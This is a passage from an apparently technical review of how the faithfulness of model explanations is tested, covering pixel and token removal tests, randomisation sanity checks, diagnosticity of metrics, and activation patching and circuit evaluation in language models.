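A deeper objection is that retraining tests a different model. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. That seems reasonable for a well-trained model. But if accuracy doesn't fall, the original model may still have used what was removed. For example, the model from Janzing and colleagues described earlier outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, although the two are always equal. An explanation that names x₁ is correct. But if a researcher removes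 x₁ and retrains, the new model uses x₂ instead, and the correct explanation scores no better than one that names an irrelevant feature.

Hooker and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden fall in accuracy as more features are removed, which would reveal a set of redundant features but not which of them the original model used. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features. In Chen and colleagues' terms, ROAR mostly tests whether an explanation is true to the data, so it can't show whether the explanation is causally faithful to a particular model.

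### Hiding which pixels are missing

Retraining also creates a new problem. For example, a model might have to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a grey hole. The retrained model can get the answer from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good explanation a bad score.

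Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this happens with real images too. They trained a classifier only on the masks, which show the pixels an explanation method had selected. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy reached almost 80% for one method, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images. A random mask gives no clue to the image's class, which may partly explain why standard methods did worse than random in ROAR.

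Rong and colleagues describe the problem with mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask reveals about the class. The third could cancel the second, but it is zero whenever the altered image shows exactly which pixels are missing, as it does when they are all replaced with the same grey.

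Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), therefore makes missing pixels hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four adjacent ones 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together.

This made the results more consistent. A good explanation method should do well whether researchers remove the most important pixels first or the least important first. The correlation between the rankings of eight methods under these two procedures was −0.01 with a fixed replacement colour and 0.61 with ROAD's replacement. Retraining also affected the rankings much less. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order of removal and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues therefore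 dropped retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds and meant they were again testing the original model.

ROAD relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it doesn't carry over to text, where averaging the words on either side can't fill in a missing one. The shape of the removed area also still matters. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each image at random from a dataset of bird photographs. A model retrained on images missing scattered pixels was 71% accurate, while one retrained on images missing a single rectangle was 28% accurate. The rectangle would therefore look like a far better explanation, even though neither mask was based on the model.

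Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps produced by real methods, which makes the selected pixels clump together. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet one type of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Another type improved them in 74 and 76. This is weaker evidence than the rectangles, because blurring can also make a map's ranking more accurate by smoothing out noise. But even without blurring, the clumping of the masks accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects while the other methods remove scattered pixels, so those two may have succeeded partly because of the shape of their masks.

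### Soft removal in language models

Language models represent each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) removes words partially by randomly setting some of these numbers to zero. If a word has an attribution of 0.8, the soft version of sufficiency keeps each number in its embedding with probability 0.8, and the soft version of comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability 0.2. No word is removed completely just because it falls above some cut-off, and the test uses the whole attribution instead of only the top few words.

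As a check, they counted how often each score ranked a real attribution above a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did so 53% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary version. Soft sufficiency did so 46% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary version. Soft removal is clearly better on this measure, but its results are still close to the 50% expected by chance.

It also introduced a bias. Huang and Chan (2026) found this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* when they applied a version of it to Llama and Mistral, two families of open language models. A method that gives high scores to many words keeps more of the text, so the output changes less and the method's soft sufficiency improves. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, while DeepLIFT, a standard attribution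 method, kept 20 and got 0.087.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every attribution to a power α, which they choose separately for each input so that the average is a fixed number π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the attribution of word i. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. The researchers repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

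With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models Huang and Chan tested. But on comprehensiveness, random scores beat three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above one half. Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. Their own method, which they had designed to produce the kind of scores that soft tests suit, had the highest average on comprehensiveness.

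Soft removal reduces the out-of-distribution problem but doesn't eliminate it. An embedding with half its numbers set to zero isn't the embedding of any word, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that their altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

### Models that tolerate gaps, and realistic replacements

Developers can also train a model on inputs with random parts missing, so that gaps are no longer unusual for it. F-Fidelity, which *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists among the attempts to deal with out-of-distribution inputs, does this by fine-tuning a model on randomly masked inputs. This takes one extra round of training, whereas ROAR needs a new model for every explanation method and level of removal. Because the gaps are random, the model also can't learn to infer the class from their shape. But fine-tuning changes the model, so a milder form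 of the objection to ROAR still applies unless the developers trained the deployed model this way from the start.

Even a perfect replacement wouldn't show that the model reached its output in the same way as before. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion scores don't show whether the model uses the same internal pathway for an altered image as it did for the original. To study this, it optimises attribution maps directly for the insertion score, then examines the network's internal computation. Huang and Chan address a related problem by running their test twice. The first time, the model can redirect its attention to other words when some are missing. The second time, they freeze its attention as it was for the original text, so that the output changes mainly because of the missing content.

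Despite these problems, removal is still the standard test. In October 2026, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* used insertion and deletion curves as its main measure of faithfulness, although it ran them with two kinds of replacement because the choice can affect the scores. The results above suggest that a good removal score means little by itself. It is more convincing if it holds up under several replacement values and if the explanation beats random masks of the same size and shape. For selected words or features, sufficiency and comprehensiveness should both be reported, since either one can miss a cause when the input contains redundant information.

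Some researchers now replace the removed content with something realistic. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* studies systems that flag unusual events in video. Its method regenerates the input instead of blanking part of it, and uses random deletions of the same number of items as a control. It estimates the causal concept effect of Goyal and colleagues, which makes the removal test a counterfactual one. The test then depends on the quality of the generator. If the generator removes a person from a scene and also alters the lighting, either change could have caused the change in the detector's output.

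## Checking whether the faithfulness tests can be trusted

Removal tests often disagree, and nobody knows the correct test results any more than the correct explanations. In a few cases, though, part of the correct result is obvious. If someone erases everything a network has learned, an explanation of what it learned should change. A test should also usually score a real explanation higher than a random one.

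### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned the first of these ideas into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a saliency map (a feature attribution for an image, displayed as a picture) for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. If the two maps match, the explanation method is ignoring what the network learned. For Inception v3, an image classifier, they randomized the weights in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until every weight was random.

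A companion test trained a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled. The network memorised the wrong labels, scoring over 95% on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. A method that gives the same map for this network as for a properly trained one can't be explaining how images relate to their labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp boundaries in an image without using any model. Such maps are easy to believe because people expect a classifier to rely on an object's outline.

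The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks, the map of a bird still looked like a bird, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at once when they kept the signs, but stayed high when they ignored them. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the input, so the outline of the input stays visible even when the gradient is noise.

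### Good methods can fail and noise can pass

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorts the test. If an image contains one handwritten digit on a blank background, a random network responds to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to. A trained network also uses the digit, so the correct maps for the two networks could look alike, and a faithful method would fail the test.

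Researchers designed tasks where the correct saliency maps had to differ between networks. In one, they added a shape to each image of a digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so the method is somewhat sensitive to the model. On ordinary photographs of a single object, though, someone looking at its map couldn't tell whether the network had learned anything.

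Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found the opposite problem, that useless explanations can pass the randomisation test. A method scores well if its maps before and after randomisation are dissimilar, so one that outputs fresh noise each time gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may account for some of their success on the test.

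Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. The network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a lake in the background of a photograph, the output can't depend on the lake, whatever g is, so a faithful map gives the lake a score near zero both before and after g is randomised. This objection is weaker when every layer is random, because no learned φ is left.

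They noticed the problem because the randomisation test contradicted a removal test, in which they replaced patches of the image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients on the randomisation test but much better on the removal test. They take this as evidence against the randomisation test, but the removal test could be the flawed one. Edges carry a lot of the information in a photograph, so blurring them probably hurts any competent classifier, and a map that only marks edges could do well on the removal test without depending on the model.

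*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the test's outcome can also depend on how the random weights are drawn, although Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two ways of drawing them.

Neither group of critics disputes that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model, so the test can still be used to reject methods. Failing it is strong evidence against a method when the correct maps for the task are known to differ, but a pass is only weak evidence that the method is faithful. Some researchers still draw stronger conclusions from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises its model layer by layer, finds that the maps change, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, although the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

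### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI has this problem and others.

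Its simplest example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and compared its activations with the sentiment of each sentence. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the correlations, but it doesn't help with the probe, because random weights still preserve some information about which words are in a sentence. A probe can therefore learn to associate "terrible" with negative sentiment even if the network never computes sentiment.

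Sparse autoencoders are vulnerable as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that these tools produce apparently interpretable features from language models with random weights. Being able to label a feature "financial distress" therefore doesn't alone show that the model learned the concept. The feature may just detect a few words that would be distinguishable in any network. Features from a trained model can still be real, but they have to outperform those that the same procedure finds in a random network.

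The paper proposes making that comparison routine. Suppose a probe is 85% accurate on a trained network and between 60% and 70% accurate on 20 random copies of it. With B random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. If the random copies had reached 84%, the probe would still be far better than chance, but its accuracy would be almost no evidence of what the network had learned. Milder controls randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained version of the network. Many of these controls need no retraining, so they take little compute.

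### Explanations as statistical estimates

Random controls catch only some errors, so the paper also proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which forms it may take, and how they measure its errors. The best explanation e is then the one that minimises

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer given by e)]

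Here q is a question drawn from the chosen set, such as "What would the output be if this activation were zero?", and D is the size of the error.

An analysis can then go wrong in four ways. The estimate may vary from one sample to the next. Every permitted explanation may fit badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Or the researchers may have measured something other than what they claim, for example by treating a successful probe of the random BERT as evidence that the model computes sentiment.

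The paper treats the case where several explanations are equally good as the most fundamental, because collecting more of the same data doesn't help. The lending model in the previous section, 0.6 max(a, b) + 0.4c, is a small example. For the applicant with all three flags, a researcher who removes one flag at a time gets scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6. A model that ignored both credit bureaus and computed 0.6 + 0.4c would give the same three scores. To tell the two models apart, the researcher has to remove a and b together, which lowers the score to 0.4 in the real model but leaves it at 1.0 in the other.

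This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence singles out one explanation. When it doesn't, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. Researchers using its framework could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers would see which questions they chose.

### Diagnosticity

Random controls can also test the metrics that score explanations. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, noticed that two metrics could reverse each other's rankings. For one sentence from a film review, LIME's explanation came first of four on one metric and last on another. To decide which metrics to trust, they defined a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

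D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Estimating this requires pairs of explanations in which the better one is known. Chan and colleagues took one explanation in each pair from an established method, such as LIME or integrated gradients, and made the other by giving every word a random score. They generated 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two kinds of text classifier.

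Comprehensiveness gave the real explanation the better score about 76% of the time, and sufficiency did so about 74% of the time. The lowest figure, about 9%, came from a metric that checks whether removing the single most important word changes the predicted class. This is far below what guessing would achieve, mostly because the calculation counts ties as misses. Removing one word rarely changes the class, so both explanations usually get the same score.

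Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These metrics also require less computation, needing five runs of the model per explanation compared with an average of 87 for two metrics based on correlations. But their results may not hold in other settings, since ordinary comprehensiveness did worse than chance in a similar comparison by Zhao and Aletras.

The pairs may also favour certain metrics. One of the established methods scores each word by how much the output falls when that word is removed, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures. The design also assumes that established methods beat random scores, but Hooker and colleagues found that three popular methods for images did worse than random. Random scores are also an easy test for a metric, and an auditor is more likely to face a false explanation that is sensible and well written.

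### Editing a model to make an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made the false explanations harder to spot. They made two edited versions of a language model, changing Rihanna's occupation to researcher in one and lawyer in the other. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" should therefore be faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second, even though it reads equally well for both. A metric's *causal diagnosticity* is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score.

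The researchers tested metrics for self-explanations on two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using four tasks. For the main results, they edited the models by putting the new facts in the prompt. They judged whether an edit had worked by checking whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the model than the other one. In a task about capital cities, it was more predictable less than half the time, so the results for that task mean little. The table averages the results for the other three tasks, which cover fact-checking, counting objects and multi-step reasoning.

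| Metric | What counts as a sign of faithfulness | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the model's reasoning doesn't affect its answer | 0.56 | 0.51–0.61 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | The same input words influence the reasoning and the answer | 0.54 | 0.49–0.60 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | The same input words influence the explanation and the answer | 0.52 | 0.47–0.56 |
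| Adding mistakes | Putting an error in the reasoning affects the answer | 0.48 | 0.41–0.58 |
| Early answering | Cutting the reasoning short affects the answer | 0.48 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Filler tokens | Replacing the reasoning with dots affects the answer | 0.46 | 0.27–0.82 |
| Simulatability | The explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.02 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Counterfactual edits | If an added word changes the answer, the explanation mentions it | 0.00 | 0.00 |

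Guessing would score 0.5. Paraphrasing was the only metric that scored above 0.5 on every task and model, including the capital cities, but the difference was statistically significant in only five of the eight cases. Filler tokens scored 0.82 on fact-checking with Qwen but only 0.28 with Gemma. When Zaman and Srivastava tried four of the metrics on versions of Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters, they found no consistent improvement with size.

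The two scores near zero again come mostly from ties. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so another model will usually predict that answer from either one. Failing to distinguish the explanations is a weakness, but these metrics don't systematically score the false one higher. Zaman and Srivastava found that metrics did much better when they measured how much the model's output changed instead of whether its answer changed. On fact-checking with Qwen, this raised the early answering score from 0.03 to 0.75.

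Edited models are a better source of known answers than random scores, but using them still assumes that the model relies on the edited fact. If a model assigns a higher probability to "Rihanna is a researcher" after an edit, it has absorbed the sentence, but it may not have used that fact to reach its answer. Some of the poor scores could therefore be caused by the edits rather than the metrics.

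### Writing the tests in one form

Psychologists often check a questionnaire by seeing whether it agrees with others that are meant to measure the same trait. Shanklin and colleagues report that Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests of this kind to metrics for saliency maps and found that the metrics don't measure the same notion of fidelity. To see where such metrics differ, Shanklin and colleagues write each one in the same form:

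Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

Here ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ is a rule for assessing the model's response to each comparison ω, and A combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight metrics this way, including these four:

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted fall in score, with a minus sign | Mean |
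| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named parts removed | Fall in score | Mean |
| Insertion | Only the top-ranked parts kept, for several numbers of parts | Score that remains | Mean |

The form covers only tests that leave the model alone, so it excludes ROAR, and it would also exclude randomising the weights.

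Shanklin and colleagues call faithfulness an incomplete concept because an attribution doesn't come with a definite claim. A score of 0.3 for debt could mean that removing debt would lower the output by 0.3, or only that debt matters more than a feature with a score of 0.2. Someone has to choose between these meanings, and Shanklin and colleagues think the choice should depend on how people will use the explanation.

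### Credit-denial notices

Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Since 1976, the law has required lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. Regulators withdrew their guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirement still stands. The official interpretation requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them. Lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

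Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, and the bank later sought a patent on it. Their method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking notices by a version of faithfulness correlation, then ask whether the law and its purposes justify each choice involved.

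They find good support for using a reference profile close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused instead of approving, and it is also supposed to help applicants see where they fell short. One of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. The bank's method allows such a reference, but its published illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

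It is still an open question how to treat factors that act together. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score only if the applicant has both. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
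| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, although improving either of the other factors would help more. If the figure for credit use was a mistake in the applicant's file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. This seems a serious defect in a document meant to help people correct errors. But ranking factors by the last column isn't always better. If either of two problems were enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one would change nothing, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues don't think the law settles the matter, so a lender that uses Shapley values has to justify the choice.

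### An incomplete concept or poor measurement

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics they study disagree because they define different quantities, and reject the rival view that they measure the same quantity with different errors. Part of their evidence is that their common form reproduces each metric's rankings exactly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because reproducing what a metric computes doesn't show that it measures what its designers wanted. For example, one could also write an exact formula for a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

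A better way to separate the two views is to test the same claim with different procedures. Rong and colleagues in effect did this when they compared the rankings produced by removing pixels in two different orders. The rankings agreed far better once the missing pixels were harder to spot, which means that much of the original disagreement was measurement error.

But poor measurement can't explain every disagreement between metrics. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness gave conflicting results for the three-flag lending model, even though every score was exact, because they measure different things. So each view is right about some disagreements. The finding of Tomsett and colleagues doesn't favour either view, since metrics would often conflict under both. Shanklin and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that a choice such as the replacement value might belong on either side.

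### Training an explainer to score well

Optimising for removal metrics is risky if those metrics can be wrong. Guo and colleagues optimised for them when training DeepFaith, a neural network that produces attributions for another model. They ran many existing explanation methods on each input, dropped near-duplicates, and discarded any explanation that scored badly on any of ten removal metrics. They trained DeepFaith to imitate the remaining explanations, then trained it further so that the sum of its attributions for a set of features would track how much the output changed when those features were removed.

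Researchers compared DeepFaith with existing methods on 12 tasks involving images, text and tables, and ranked every method on the same ten metrics. DeepFaith had the best average rank on all 12 tasks, though it tied with other methods on two. It explained an image classification in about 3 milliseconds, compared with 95 for integrated gradients.

The ranking shows that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence of faithfulness, because DeepFaith was scored with the same metrics used to select its training examples. All ten metrics involve removing or replacing parts of the input, so they may share the same flaws, and a network trained to score well could learn to exploit them. A high rank also doesn't guarantee a good score. On one set of ImageNet photographs, one of the metrics gave a correlation of only 0.026 between DeepFaith's attributions and the effects of removing features,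 where 1 would be perfect.

After training, DeepFaith computes an attribution from the input alone, without running the model it explains. If someone randomised that model's weights, DeepFaith would produce the same attribution, the failure that Adebayo and colleagues designed their test to catch. Retraining DeepFaith on the changed model would address this. A developer who updates a model without retraining the explainer would have the same problem and could not detect it from the explanations.

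## Testing explanations of a model's internals by intervening on them

Researchers can change a network's activations as well as its input. This lets them check explanations that removal tests can't, such as the claim that a chatbot declines harmful requests because of one component in its twelfth layer. Such claims belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a network learned in training.

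### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
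3. Let the rest of the network compute as usual and read the answer.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. To study refusal, a researcher could store an activation while a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, copy it into a run on a request for a cake recipe, and see whether the chatbot refuses that request too.

Ablation is meant to remove whatever a component contributes. As with missing pixels, the researcher has to choose a replacement value. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may rely on the usual value, so zero can disrupt them in unrelated ways. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, which removes what varies across those inputs and keeps what they have in common. Resample ablation uses the activation from one other input.

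If patching makes the chatbot refuse to give the cake recipe, the activation is sufficient for refusal in that setting. To find out whether refusal depends on that activation, the researcher has to ablate it during the bomb request.

### What the evidence on refusal supports

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers v that researchers add to the activations h at a chosen strength α, giving h + αv. Steering provides stronger evidence than a probe, which shows only that a layer contains information about refusal. If the chatbot refuses more often as α grows, researchers can use v to control refusal, but this doesn't show that the chatbot uses v when it refuses without steering. The vector might mix refusal with something else, such as a formal tone, and a different vector might work just as well. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the vector works on other kinds of prompts, and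 that it affects refusal without affecting much else, before calling it the model's refusal variable.

Suppose someone tricks a chatbot into giving bomb-making instructions. A researcher could use a single-prompt counterfactual to ask which change to the activations would have made the chatbot decline. The answer applies to that run, and the same change may not stop a different trick from working.

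Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching isn't enough to answer counterfactual questions, which also require a model of what stays fixed. This requirement seems too strict for questions about activations, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random draws. But it does apply to questions about concepts, such as whether the chatbot would have declined if it had recognised the danger.

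In a survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main annotation under human oversight. Most of the overstated claims were one rung too high on Pearl's ladder of causation, such as calling a patching result "the circuit". But 12.4% of all claims were two rungs too high, such as concluding from a probe that the model "encodes" a concept. The problem was as common in the body of the papers as in the abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

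The figure is uncertain, however. Leaving out claims that rest only on conventional phrases lowers it to 47.0%. When seven language models repeated the classification from fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 itself produced a figure of 41.9%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the seven models scored 0.66 on the strength of the methods but 0.56 on the strength of the wording. Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. They also coded hedged claims such as "may encode" at full strength. Their codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist they offer other researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom one. The survey is good evidence that overstatement is common, but not that it affects half of all claims.

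### A circuit in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The paper examines how the 2019 model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers the right answer, the indirect object "Mary", to "John" 99.3% of the time.

They focused on attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this signal to keep later heads from attending to "John". A third group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

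Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on a sentence and replaced one head's activation with the activation it had when the names in the sentence were changed to three unrelated ones. They made this replacement only along direct paths from that head to a chosen later component, which separated the head's direct influence from its influence through other heads.

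They then tested the whole circuit. Let F be the average gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, M the full model, and C the circuit, which they ran by mean-ablating every head outside it. C∖K is the circuit with a further set of heads K ablated. They proposed three criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small | 0.46, against a full gap of 3.56 |
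| Completeness | \|F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)\| is small for every K in the circuit | Small for most sets they tried, but 3.09 for the worst |
| Minimality | For every head v, some K makes \|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K and v))\| large | At least 1% of the full gap for every head |

The circuit is faithful in that it recovers 87% of the model's performance. It also needs to be complete, because networks contain redundant parts. If two groups of heads can each find the right name, a circuit with only one of them is still faithful. Ablating that group in both the circuit and the full model exposes the omission, because the circuit fails while the full model still works. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the model's performance fell by only 5% because backup heads that had previously done little took over. They added eight of these heads to the circuit.

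Even so, a search for the worst K found sets where the circuit and the model differed by almost as much as the full gap, so the circuit still leaves out something important. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had a faithfulness difference of only 0.1, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete explanation.

The explanation did help Wang and colleagues find a weakness in the model. Since the circuit relies on detecting repeated names, they added a sentence that repeated "Mary", and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the model did so only 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

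### Scores that change with the ablation

The 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the GPT-2 circuit with small changes:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. The median was well over 100% in the version that best matches the original hypothesis, which specifies connections and positions in the text.
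- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating heads at every position in the text, instead of only at positions outside the circuit, also lowered the score.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher score than averaging the gaps first.

Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

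Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, and they don't conclude that one procedure is correct. Every test sentence calls for a name, so mean ablation preserves that information and the circuit only has to choose the right name. Zero ablation removes the information, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name. In small hand-built networks, three search methods that used resample ablation seemed to miss part of the correct circuit when it was defined with zero ablation, but recovered it perfectly when it was defined with resample ablation.

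The same choice would affect a circuit for refusal. If the averages come only from harmful requests, every ablated component still carries the information that the request is harmful. The resulting circuit could omit the part of the chatbot that detects harmful requests, which may be the part a safety researcher most wants to find.

This answer covers the choice between zero and mean ablation, but not every difference that Miller and colleagues found. The score also changed with the order in which a researcher averages and the number of sentences used to compute the mean activation, and neither of these corresponds to a different question about names. A circuit that looks good only with a particular averaging order or number of sentences has weak support.

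### Causal abstraction

A list of important components doesn't explain what they compute. Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm by matching each of its variables to a part of the network. The formal definition, set out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), requires that intervening on a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network.

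Suppose someone proposes that a chatbot refuses a request if it is harmful and the company running the chatbot hasn't permitted it. A researcher thinks a certain activation stores whether the request is harmful, and tests this with two prompts that the chatbot answers:

| Run | Harmful? | Permitted? | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | No | No | Answer |
| Prompt B | Yes | Yes | Answer |
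| Prompt A with "harmful" taken from B | Yes | No | Refuse |

The last row is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs the chatbot on prompt A but patches in the activation from prompt B. A refusal would be good evidence for the explanation because the chatbot normally refuses neither prompt, so the patch can't simply have carried over B's output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network does what the algorithm predicts.

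A variable in the proposed algorithm may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often match it to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the direction for which swapping in values from other inputs changes the model's output most nearly as the algorithm predicts.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues showed that this kind of search can find a direction that works when patched but that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

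h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The variation in h₁ has pushed h₂ to a value it never normally takes, activating a dormant pathway that makes the patch work as if this direction stored the input.

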